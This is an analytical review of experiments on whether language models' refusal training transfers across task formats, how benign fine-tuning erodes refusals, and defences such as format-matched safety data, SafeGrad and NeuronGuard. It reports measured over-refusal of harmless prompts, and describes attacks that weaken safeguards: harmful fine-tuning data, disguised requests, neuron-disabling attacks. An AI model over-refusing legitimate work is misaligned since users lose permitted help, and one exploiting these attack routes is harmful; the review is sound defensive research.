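Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 2,000 harmful questions from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of them refusals. They also had it rewrite each question as an instruction with the same answer, so that a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. They then trained separate copies of Meta's first LLaMA model on the questions, the instructions, or an even mix of both. The training data also included 20,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with helpful answers.

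A separate model then scored the responses to malicious prompts for harmfulness. Copies trained on refused questions had low average scores, so some of the refusals transferred. But they carried out malicious instructions more often than copies trained on refused instructions. Copies trained on the even mix also gave safer responses than those trained on questions alone, although only half of the refusals in the mix were in instruction form.

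This is close to a clean test of transfer because the two versions have the same subject matter and refusals and are similar in length. The harmless examples may explain part of the gap, because they were instructions with helpful answers. A model trained on refusals only after questions could therefore lower its loss partly by learning to refuse questions and carry out instructions. Including refused instructions in the training data would break that association.

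Bianchi and colleagues point out that they built many test prompts from a few fixed phrases, so the gap might differ with more varied wording. Their comparison of formats also relies on harmfulness scores, which fall whenever a model refuses more requests of every kind.

Adding 500 to 1,000 refused instructions to the 20,000 harmless examples was enough to make responses much less harmful. With 2,000, however, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Its scores on standard knowledge tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

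Bianchi and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with hateful claims, then told them to write arguments for the same claims. Even the model fine-tuned without any safety data answered the questions safely, usually by disagreeing, but wrote the arguments when told to. A safe answer to a question therefore doesn't always come from refusal training, though a researcher can easily mistake it for a refusal. When it comes from something else, the model's compliance with the matching instruction doesn't show that a refusal failed to transfer.

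### From one document task to four others

Fu and colleagues borrowed this training method for *Cross-Task Defense* but replaced the short requests with long documents. They collected 2,000 harmful documents from earlier attacks on language models and from BeaverTails. To get varied refusals, they had Llama-2-7B respond to the documents under a cautious system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message) and kept the responses that began with a refusal phrase.

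Each training run combined 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples with 10 to 2,000 refusals for a single task: summarizing, translating from English into Chinese, labelling sentiment, restoring capital letters or predicting the next sentence. The researchers tested each model on 100 other harmful documents, using prompts worded differently from those in training. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B processed the documents, averaged over the four tasks not covered by its refusal training.

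| Llama-2-7B learned to refuse | 10 refusals | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 93.5% | 55.3% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| Translating | 93.0% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 51.0% | 64.3% |
| Labelling sentiment | 94.3% | 73.3% | 54.8% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Restoring capitals | 93.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 55.5% | 59.0% |

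When trained with 10 refusals, the model processed nearly everything, while the released Llama-2-7B refused most harmful documents in the 2023 measurements. Either the starting model had no refusal training or the Alpaca examples had erased it. Either way, the refusals in the other columns must come mostly from the new training.

Refusals transferred between document tasks. Training a model on 500 refusals of one task instead of 10 cut its compliance on the other tasks by 34 to 56 percentage points, depending on which task it had learned to refuse. But the transfer was incomplete. Even the best model trained on 500 refusals processed 38% of the harmful documents in the other tasks, and the rest processed 54% to 62%.

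Training on more than 500 refusals did not help much. With 2,000, four of the five Llama-2 models complied more often on the untrained tasks than with 500. Overfitting is a possible reason, since a model trained on many refused summaries might learn to associate refusal with requests for summaries. Chance could also explain some of the increase. Each figure is based on only 100 documents, so a difference of a few points means little, and repeated training runs could well differ by more than that.

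Summarization was the best task to train on for Llama-2 at every amount from 100 refusals up. Fu and colleagues connect this with their earlier finding that models were most willing to summarize harmful documents, and suggest that developers start with the task their model refuses least often. The comparison is not quite fair, because each row averages a different set of four tasks. The row for the model trained on refused summaries leaves out summarization, while all the others include it. If summarization is the hardest task to protect, that row will look better than it should.

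This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The rows for summarizing and translating share three of their four test tasks, but their averages at 500 refusals are 16.3 points apart. If the two models refused equally often on each shared task, their rates on the fourth would have to differ by 65 points to produce that gap.

The older Llama-1-7B gives less support for starting with summarization.

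| Llama-1-7B learned to refuse | 10 refusals | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 98.2% | 86.8% | 57.5% | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Translating | 98.8% | 87.0% | 36.3% | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Labelling sentiment | 99.5% | 90.8% | 41.8% | 69.0% | 56.8% |
| Restoring capitals | 97.8% | 82.0% | 49.3% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 98.8% | 88.8% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 33.5% |

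Summarization was the worst task to train on with 500 refusals. It became the best only with 2,000 refusals, when compliance on the other tasks fell to 22.0%, the lowest figure in either table.

That low figure is poor evidence of transfer, because the same model also refused to summarize many harmless texts. In tests by Fu and colleagues, it summarized 62 of 100 harmless texts from BeaverTails and only 28 of 100 ordinary news articles. When trained on 500 refused summaries, it had still summarized 82 of the news articles, so the sharp drop came between 500 and 1,000 training refusals. (The rejection rate of about 80% that they report for 500 refusals must reflect other tasks or other training runs.) Llama-2, by contrast, still summarized 97 of the news articles and 93 of the harmless BeaverTails texts after training on 500 refused summaries, so its refusals evidently depended on the content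 of the document.

It is unclear why the older model over-refused so much. The harmless training examples were general instructions, and probably included few long documents with prompts like those in the five tasks. Llama-1 may have learned to refuse tasks that follow a long document. Llama-2 was trained on the same data and did not have this problem, so a better starting model can apparently learn a narrower rule from the same examples.

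### Mixing the document tasks

In further runs, Fu and colleagues kept the total number of refusals the same but divided them equally among the five tasks. This reduced compliance most for restoring capitals, which had been the hardest task to protect. After training on 500 refused requests to restore capitals, Llama-2 still restored them in 75% of the harmful documents. After training on 100 such refusals and 400 from the other four tasks, it did so in 30%.

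So 400 refusals from other tasks increased refusal on this task far more than 400 additional refusals from the task itself. The single-task model also refused more often on the four tasks it had not been trained on, where it processed 59.5% of documents on average, than on the one it had been trained on. It is unclear why direct training worked so badly. Restoring capitals requires little attention to a text's meaning, and examples from tasks that do require it may be better at teaching a model to recognize harmful content.

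Mixing the tasks only slightly reduced how often Llama-2 summarized harmless documents. With 500 refusals, it summarized 96% of the news articles instead of 97%, and 87% of the harmless BeaverTails texts instead of 93%. Ruling out over-refusal as the cause of the 30% would also require knowing how often the mixed model restored capitals in harmless documents. Mixing the tasks hurt Llama-1 much more, reducing the news articles it summarized from 82% to 29%.

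Fu and colleagues concede that mixed training still let many harmful documents through, and that an equal split may not be best. A larger share of summaries and a smaller share of sentiment labels, for example, might work better. They also did not train any model on open questions, so they could not test transfer from short requests.

### Baseline refusals in four formats

*Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Multitask Mayhem*, tested models on 205 harmful prompts: 50 requests to write text, 51 to write code, 49 to translate and 55 to classify. GPT-4o judged whether the model had carried out or refused each request, and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% to 97% of the responses. The table shows how often six released models complied before any further training.

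| Model | Text | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 12.0% | 91.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 39.2% | 29.4% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 5.8% | 18.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0% | 56.8% | 24.4% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10.0% | 61.2% | 23.6% |

All six models refused every request to write harmful text. GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-mini refused translation least often, while the other four refused classification least often. Llama-2 behaved similarly in the 2023 measurements, where it refused translation more than any other task. In both studies, it refused translation slightly more often than classification. The different order comes from the other models. Jan and colleagues had no harmful summarization prompts, so their results do not show whether models refuse summarization least often.

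Each prompt accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences are unreliable. Llama-2's 3-point gap between translation and classification is a difference of one or two prompts.

The tasks also differ greatly in content, which their names don't make clear. Many of the translation items ask the model to translate short hateful sentences or posts from French into English, which OpenAI's October 2025 rules would generally allow. The classification items are often multiple-choice questions that ask the model to complete a stereotype or choose the best way to commit a crime. The case for refusing these is stronger because the model would be giving an opinion or advice instead of labelling a text. A rate of 90% for translation is therefore less worrying than the same rate for classification.

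### What ordinary fine-tuning did to the baseline

Jan and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time. The tasks were summarizing scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English and labelling the sentiment of financial news.

Training on code was the most damaging for Llama, which then complied with 90.2% of the harmful code requests, all of the translations and 90.9% of the classifications. GPT-4o mini changed most after training on translation, when its compliance with harmful classification requests rose from 51.8% to 91.1%. Gemini's compliance with the same requests rose from 23.2% to 55.4% after training on harmless classification. Some rates fell, such as the share of harmful texts that Gemini translated, which went from 14.3% to 6.1% after training on summaries, a difference of four prompts.

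Compliance with requests for harmful text stayed between 0% and 4% in all twelve fine-tuned models. A customer who tested a model only on these requests would have concluded that fine-tuning had done almost no damage.

The three models had different training settings, so their results are not a fair ranking of how well each resists fine-tuning. Llama was trained for one epoch with a batch size of 2, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini were trained for five epochs with a batch size of 16. The paper's percentage changes are also unreliable. It reports the increase in GPT-4o mini's harmful code rate from 12% to 48% as 75%, but it is 300%. The comparisons here therefore use only the rates.

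### Refusals in one form and in four

For the main test of transfer, the researchers added refusals to the harmless fine-tuning data. One version used 200 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset of short requests for text. Another drew on a new dataset of 2,020 prompts covering text, code, translation and classification. Jan and colleagues describe both versions as adding 20% safety data.

The next table averages each model's harmful-compliance rates over the four fine-tuning tasks.

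| Model and type of harmful request | No safety data | Refusals in text form | Refusals in four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: code | 18.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini: translation | 92.9% | 52.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o mini: classification | 63.4% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: code | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: translation | 8.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: classification | 42.5% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
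| Llama-3.1-8B: code | 46.6% | 18.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: translation | 77.4% | 52.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: classification | 84.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |

Training on refusals in text form transferred well to code and fairly well to classification. It achieved 88% of the reduction in harmful classification that training on all four forms did for GPT-4o mini, and 55% for Llama. It transferred least to translation, where it achieved 47% of the reduction for GPT-4o mini, 36% for Llama and none for Gemini, which had translated few of the harmful texts to begin with.

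This order makes some sense. A harmful code request describes what the user wants in plain English, as a request for harmful text does, and many classification items are multiple-choice questions. In a translation prompt, the instruction is harmless, and the harmful content appears only in the foreign text that follows.

The averages hide a striking difference between Llama's fine-tuning tasks. These are its rates for harmful translation alone:

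| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on | No safety data | Refusals in text form | Refusals in four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 43.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Classification | 68.6% | 36.0% | 0% |
| Code | 100% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Translation | 98.0% | 98.0% | 35.0% |

After fine-tuning on summarization, text-form refusals reduced harmful translation to 2.0%. The released model's rate was 29.4%, so the new refusals did more than restore what fine-tuning had removed. They transferred to translation even though the new data contained no translation refusals. After fine-tuning on translation, the same refusals had no effect on harmful translation, although they cut harmful classification from 91% to 52.7% and harmful code from 25.5% to 2%.

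The 1,000 examples of complying with translation requests probably outweighed anything the model might have learned about translation from 200 refusals in another form. Refusals in text form can apparently spread to translation, but only if the training data do not teach the model to comply with translation requests. Code shows the same pattern. When the refusals were in text form, Llama complied with 60% of harmful code requests after training on code, and with at most 10% after training on anything else.

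Even with refusals in all four formats, some harmful output remained, mainly in the format of the harmless data. The rate of harmful translation stayed at 35% after fine-tuning on translation, and the rate of harmful code stayed at 14% after fine-tuning on code. Both rates fell to zero after fine-tuning on the other tasks. A developer who knows the customer's task could match the refusals to its format.

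GPT-4o mini fits this explanation less well. With text-form refusals, it translated 57.1% of the harmful texts after training on translation and 61.2% after training on summarization. It had translated over 90% of them before any fine-tuning. OpenAI may have meant it to translate such texts, in which case the refusal training had to change a trained behavior instead of restoring a lost one.

### Alternative explanations and costs

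Subject matter could partly explain the four-form dataset's advantage. Its translation examples include material from a collection of toxic online comments, and the translation test consists largely of hateful sentences. The text-form data cover a broad range of harms, but a model trained on them may have seen fewer insults and slurs. A fairer comparison would use the same toxic comments in requests for text and in translation requests, and train one model on each set.

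That is not enough to explain Llama's results, however. All four of its fine-tuning runs used the same text-form data and were tested on the same harmful translations. Only the harmless data differed, yet the rate ranged from 2% to 98%. That difference corresponds to about 47 of the 49 translation prompts, so chance is not a plausible explanation either.

To check for over-refusal, Jan and colleagues gave each model harmless prompts from the same source as its fine-tuning data. Adding refusals in four forms lowered the rate of answering by at most 4 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama, but by about 12 points for Gemini on both summarization and translation. The harmless prompts, which included scientific papers and financial headlines, were easy cases. A news report that quotes a slur, or a threat that a victim needs to have translated, would be a much harder test of over-refusal. The study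 reports no such check for the models with text-form refusals, so it cannot show whether one kind of refusal causes more over-refusal than the other.

Training on fewer refusals gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on all four tasks at once with 5% safety data in four forms. Harmful compliance was 0% for text, 10% for code, 8% for translation and 25.5% for classification. On harmless prompts, the model answered all the text, code and classification requests, but only 78% of the translations. On a second, more varied set, it answered 93% of the translations and 82% of the classification questions. The new refusals affected harmless requests most in translation and classification, the formats in which the released model had complied most with harmful requests or lost its refusals most easily.

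Separate filters had a similar weakness. On the released Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard, Meta's model for checking prompts and responses for harmful content, reduced harmful code from 39.2% to 5.9%. It reduced harmful translation only from 29.4% to 23.5% and harmful classification from 80.4% to 65.5%. OpenAI's moderation tool was much better at catching harmful translations, reducing GPT-4o mini's from 91.8% to 28.6%, but it hardly affected classification. Adding a filter does not solve the format problem if the filter was built for the same kinds of requests as the model's refusals.

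Fu and colleagues found substantial transfer between document tasks, and Jan and colleagues found that transfer from short requests ranged from almost complete to none. No published experiment seems to have trained a base model on refused questions alone and then tested it on summarizing, translating and extracting information from documents that answer those questions.

### When refusals spread to other tasks

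A small experiment suggests why transfer varies so much. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, with examples in the prompt showing which to copy. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task, while a tenth of the fine-tuning data still had them perform the other.

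Some models were trained equally on both tasks from the start and used the same part of the network for each. When these models learned to refuse one task, they also began refusing the other, especially early in fine-tuning. Other models started with a training mix that was 90% one task and moved gradually to an even mix. They developed partly separate pathways, and their refusals were mostly limited to the intended task.

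Bruijns and colleagues count the spread as over-refusal because the model was supposed to keep doing the second job. A developer might want the same kind of spread when a large model is asked to summarize harmful documents. The experiment suggests that wanted and unwanted spread come from shared mechanisms, so a developer may find it hard to encourage one without the other. The evidence is limited because copying symbols involves no notion of harm, and only 22 of the 100 models with equal practice learned both jobs well enough to be included in the comparison.

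Refusals can also depend on a particular instruction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half of the training prompts told it to do so. When the test prompts omitted that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Admitting ignorance is different from refusing a harmful request, but a safety refusal could depend just as much on the prompt's wording.

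In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) closed a gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense, but it also refused more harmless requests as they added more of these examples. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary skills often transferred to an altered form of text much better than refusals did, but only 10% of the training data in their main comparison was harmful.

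### Harm that the model has to infer

In all these experiments, the harmful content is stated somewhere in the prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) examines requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from the text it receives. It compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with two versions given further safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1.

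| Model | Complied when harm was stated | Complied when harm had to be inferred | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0% | 65.8% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45.0% | 36.4% |

The two safety-trained versions look equally good on stated harm, but STAR-1 complied more than twice as often as SafePATH on inferred harm. Both improved on the original model, so the training transferred to some extent. However, both also refused more than a third of the harmless prompts, so general reluctance could account for part of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for much of the difference between the two, because their over-refusal rates differ by only about 5 points, while their compliance rates on inferred harm differ by 27.

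The harmless prompts were short questions that look dangerous, while the harmful purposes were spread through longer texts, so over-refusal on long harmless texts might be higher or lower than the measured rate. The compliance rates are also conservative because the researchers counted a response as harmful only if the judge gave it the highest of five scores. A response that revealed part of what the text implied would have counted as safe.

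## Fine-tuning experiments: how ordinary task training erodes refusals, and two remedies

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that customers can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even with one pass through the harmless instructions in Alpaca. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) quote results in which the model complied with 16.1% of harmful instructions after training on Alpaca and 12.1% after training on Dolly, a similar collection. In their own tests, the released Llama-2-7B complied with none of these harmful instructions.

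### Which harmless examples do most damage

Some harmless examples erode refusals much more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched Alpaca for examples whose internal representations in Llama-2-7B closely resemble those of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The 100 closest matches were mostly lists. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that training on these 100 examples alone raised the model's harmful-compliance rate from zero to 40.7%.

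The researchers then sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of examples with similar representations, this time without using harmful examples as a guide. Training the model on 100 random examples from a group of list questions raised the rate to 56.3%. On Dolly, the two selection methods gave rates of 52.3% and 68.7%. For comparison, training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate to 75%.

They conclude that the damage comes from training on examples that closely resemble one another, whatever their format. But the examples they chose from Alpaca were lists, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the list format. Training on equally similar examples in another format, such as short biographies, would help separate the two. Lists themselves could be damaging because a recipe and a set of bomb-making instructions are both series of steps, so training that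 makes a model more likely to write one may also make it more likely to write the other.

### The same examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into eight other languages, so that the training data differed in language but not in content. They trained six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on one language at a time. The table shows how often three of the models complied with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, asked in English.

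| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

For Gemma and Llama, training in Hindi weakened English refusals more than training in English did. Qwen complied with harmful requests less often after training, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so it had probably become worse rather than safer. The training settings were stronger than usual, but Gemma's compliance rate still rose under milder settings, to between 36.8% and 44.8%.

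The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when trained and tested in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. A customer who fine-tuned this model on Portuguese data and checked it in English could have concluded that it had become safer. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably reveal the damage either.

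In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The share of answers to harmful Korean prompts that an automatic judge flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs, though automatic judges can overstate such changes. There was no detectable change in English. Removing the Korean examples from the training data made no detectable difference.

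Three native Korean speakers then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. They found increases in unsafe answers of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points after training, compared with 14.1 for the judge. After training, the judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the answers to harmless Korean prompts, so its ratings seem to depend partly on a change in style.

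Nikkumbh and colleagues also changed the weights at random by the same amount as fine-tuning had, and refusals did not detectably weaken. This fits the theory that the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size.

### Mathematics and the choice of training loss

The choice of training loss may also affect how much refusals erode. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with six losses on school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They tested it on harmful requests disguised in five ways, such as role-play. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models complied with harmful requests at similar rates whichever loss was used. After 200,000 or more, the rates had diverged among the models trained on mathematics, and they rose fastest under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and under DPO, a common form of preference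 training.

Two other methods did better at 800,000 tokens of mathematics. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with training to prefer one response over another, ended with 8.7% harmful compliance and solved 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts so that the model associates the behavior with those requests, ended with 9.3% harmful compliance and solved 73.5% of the problems.

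The evidence that the loss matters is much weaker when results are averaged over all amounts of training. On mathematics, ORPO averaged 6.8%, supervised fine-tuning 8.5% and a loss that penalizes drift from the original model 11.5%. On the other three subjects, all six averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of almost two points. ORPO was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses and supervised fine-tuning was not, so some of ORPO's advantage may come from the data. But DPO also used such pairs and did not benefit in the same way.

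### Safety data in the format of the customer's task

Eiras and colleagues studied seven datasets in which each item has a definite right answer. The datasets cover true-or-false questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and sentence completion (HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande). They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset for one pass, then tested it on two sets of harmful requests.

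In their usual form, none of the datasets measurably weakened refusals. Compliance with harmful instructions stayed at 0%, and compliance with a separate set of harmful questions fell below the released model's 19%. The researchers therefore tested their remedy mainly on versions they had altered to weaken refusals.

The remedy is to rewrite the safety data for each customer. The developer gives a second language model some of the customer's training examples and a set of refused requests from Bianchi and colleagues. This model rephrases the requests to match the format and style of the customer's prompts, and the developer adds them to the fine-tuning data. The rephrased requests still differ from the customer's prompts in content, so the fine-tuned model can learn to do the task on harmless material and refuse when a prompt of the same form asks for something harmful.

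The researchers compared mixing in the rewritten safety data with mixing in the same data unchanged, or only its 100 longest examples. When safety data made up half of the mix, the rewritten version kept compliance with harmful instructions below 1% on all the datasets they tested, while the alternatives gave rates of 5% to 84%. When the rewritten data made up only 1% of the mix, compliance was still below 5% in most cases. In the hardest case, neither alternative brought compliance below 40% at any proportion up to half.

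In one test, the customer's prompts came in several styles. Training on them without safety data gave a rate of 7.5%. Adding the unchanged safety data raised it to 27.9%, while adding the rewritten data instead reduced it to zero. The researchers call the increase surprising and do not explain it. The model may have learned to refuse requests in the plain style and comply with all others, much as the models of Bianchi and colleagues may have done with questions and instructions.

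The results were similar for GPT-3.5 on PIQA with 10% safety data. Rewritten refusals brought harmful compliance to 0% for every version of the dataset, while unchanged refusals left it as high as 23.9%. The remedy did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary version of PIQA, which was 89.1% with the rewritten data and 86.9% with no safety data.

Rewriting the safety data has drawbacks. The developer has to do it for every customer, and a customer could write training examples that sabotage it. On 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, models trained on the rewritten data usually refused more often than models trained on the alternatives. They still refused less often than the released Llama-2-7B, which refused 78% of them.

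### Is ordinary task training harmless?

Eiras and colleagues conclude that well-meaning customers are unlikely to damage refusals when they train on a specific task, but other experiments contradict this. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests custom chat models built from Llama-2 using general conversations and about 7,700 refusals. After these models were trained to summarize 16,000 messenger conversations, their compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.3% to 29.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 9.0% to 53.3% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

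The starting models could explain much of the disagreement. Meta's released chat model had gone through far more safety training than a base model given 7,700 refusals, and its refusals may be harder to remove. The answers in the training data also differ. Many of Eiras and colleagues' tasks have very short answers, such as a letter or "true", and a model that has learned to reply in a word can hardly write harmful instructions. Short answers cannot be the whole explanation, because training on mathematics problems, which require worked solutions, did no damage either.

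The choice of tests matters at least as much. Eiras and colleagues tested only requests for harmful answers, not requests to translate or classify harmful texts. Several of the models that Jan and colleagues fine-tuned would have passed such a test, even though their refusals were much weaker in other formats. The finding that task training is harmless may therefore hold only for questions.

In the summarization experiment, the safety data did not need to match the task's format. Safety data in ordinary question-and-instruction form, at 3% of the mix, cut harmful compliance after summarization training from 29.7% to 2.7%. With Alpaca, the same proportion cut it only from 32.3% to 21.7%. Alpaca trains the model to comply with general instructions, which competes directly with refusing harmful ones, whereas training on conversation summaries does not compete with refusal when the test consists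 of questions. This matches the pattern Jan and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B's harmful translations.

One result seems to be evidence against matching the format. The team also selected the refusals that most closely resembled the customer's later task in the model's internal representations, and used them in the original safety training. These refusals were less durable. After summarization training, the 13-billion-weight model complied with 80.3% of harmful requests if its safety training had used the 5,000 most similar refusals, and 70.0% if it had used the 5,000 least similar.

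The timing of the safety training probably explains the difference. In this experiment, the model learned the refusals first and was then trained only on the task, so nothing in the later data protected them. Eiras and colleagues included refusals in the task training, where each one can offset some of the damage. A developer could reasonably use varied refusals in the original safety training and matched ones whenever a customer fine-tunes the model.

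### SafeGrad

The second remedy is gradient surgery. The best-known version for refusals is SafeGrad, which Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) designed for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It protects against customers who slip harmful examples into that data, so its main tests address deliberate attacks more than accidental erosion.

SafeGrad does not train on written refusals. It uses a small set of harmful prompts and penalizes the model for responding to them differently from the original. For each next token, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

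D = Σ P₀(w) log(P₀(w) / P(w)),

where P₀(w) is the probability that the original model gives to token w, P(w) is the probability under the model in training, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the original begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and the fine-tuned model does so with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37, treating all other openings as one outcome. It is zero if the probabilities are identical.

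SafeGrad uses the gradient of this penalty as the safety gradient in a one-sided projection. It multiplies this gradient by a weight ρ, normally 1, before adding it to the task gradient.

Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of sentiment labelling, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. They also tried topic labelling and mathematics. SafeGrad used 100 safety examples. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that Gemma answered unsafely after sentiment training, according to an automatic judge.

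| Harmful share of training data | No protection | Refusals mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Three other defences had average unsafe rates between 11.7% and 32.8%, compared with 4.0% for SafeGrad. On the sentiment task, SafeGrad reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 94.3% without protection. It did about as well on the other tasks and models, with average unsafe rates between 2.9% and 5.8%.

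It is unclear how much of SafeGrad's results comes from the projection. The method that mixes in refusals adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 others, so they make up about 9% of the training data, whereas SafeGrad uses a separate safety batch at every step and gives its loss the same weight as the task loss. None of the five baselines trains on a weighted sum of SafeGrad's two losses without the projection. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the unsafe rate from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%, but Yi and colleagues kept the projection on in those tests.

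SafeGrad's unsafe rate depended on the safety loss. With only 10 safety examples, it was 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with training on written refusals. The penalty requires running the original model alongside the new one, and the full method used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as unprotected fine-tuning.

For customers with harmless data, the most important measurement is the cosine between the task and safety gradients. It was −0.16 when all the customer's data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. The gradients therefore did not conflict on average on harmless data, so SafeGrad would act mostly as a weighted sum of the two, although noise could still trigger the projection on individual batches. No projection happens in the first step, because the model is still identical to the original and the penalty's gradient is zero.

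### NeuronGuard's random order

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report much more frequent conflict. Their method protects released models against disguised requests and attackers who switch off the neurons that refusals depend on. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly finds the 5% of neurons in each layer that best indicate a harmful prompt, switches them off and trains the rest of the model to refuse. It also trains the intact model to refuse and penalizes differences between the two versions.

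When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, projects it and leaves the other unchanged. Neither goal has lasting priority, whereas SafeGrad always protects safety. In the two-weight example from the theory section, NeuronGuard would lower the refusal loss by 2η on half the steps and raise it by about 1.5η on the other half.

In sentiment training with Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues found that the gradients conflicted in "a large fraction" of steps, but they give no percentage. The customer's data were harmless, so this seems to contradict SafeGrad's cosine of 0.02. Both could be right, because when the average cosine is near zero, noise alone can produce conflicts in almost half of all batches. NeuronGuard's safety loss also trains the model to do something new, which is to keep refusing after it loses important neurons, so the loss's gradient need not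 be small at the start.

The defence worked well against the attacks it was built for. With Llama, disguised requests succeeded at most 1% of the time after sentiment training, compared with 15–35% without protection. Attacks that switched off neurons succeeded 4% of the time instead of 89%. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 92%, one percentage point lower than without protection.

Gao and colleagues also removed the projection and trained on the plain sum of the losses. Accuracy fell to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative, and disguised requests succeeded 10% to 15% of the time. Projecting both gradients, as PCGrad does, gave 66% accuracy. Such a large drop in accuracy is unusual. Eiras and colleagues lost little accuracy when safety data made up half of their mix, so Gao's results may be weaker evidence for random-order projection than they appear.

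The weight on the safety loss may have been badly chosen for a plain sum. Gao and colleagues report trying weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 only with the projection on, where accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%. PCGrad lost most of its early advantage when it was compared with a well-tuned weighted sum, and neither SafeGrad nor NeuronGuard has yet been compared with one.

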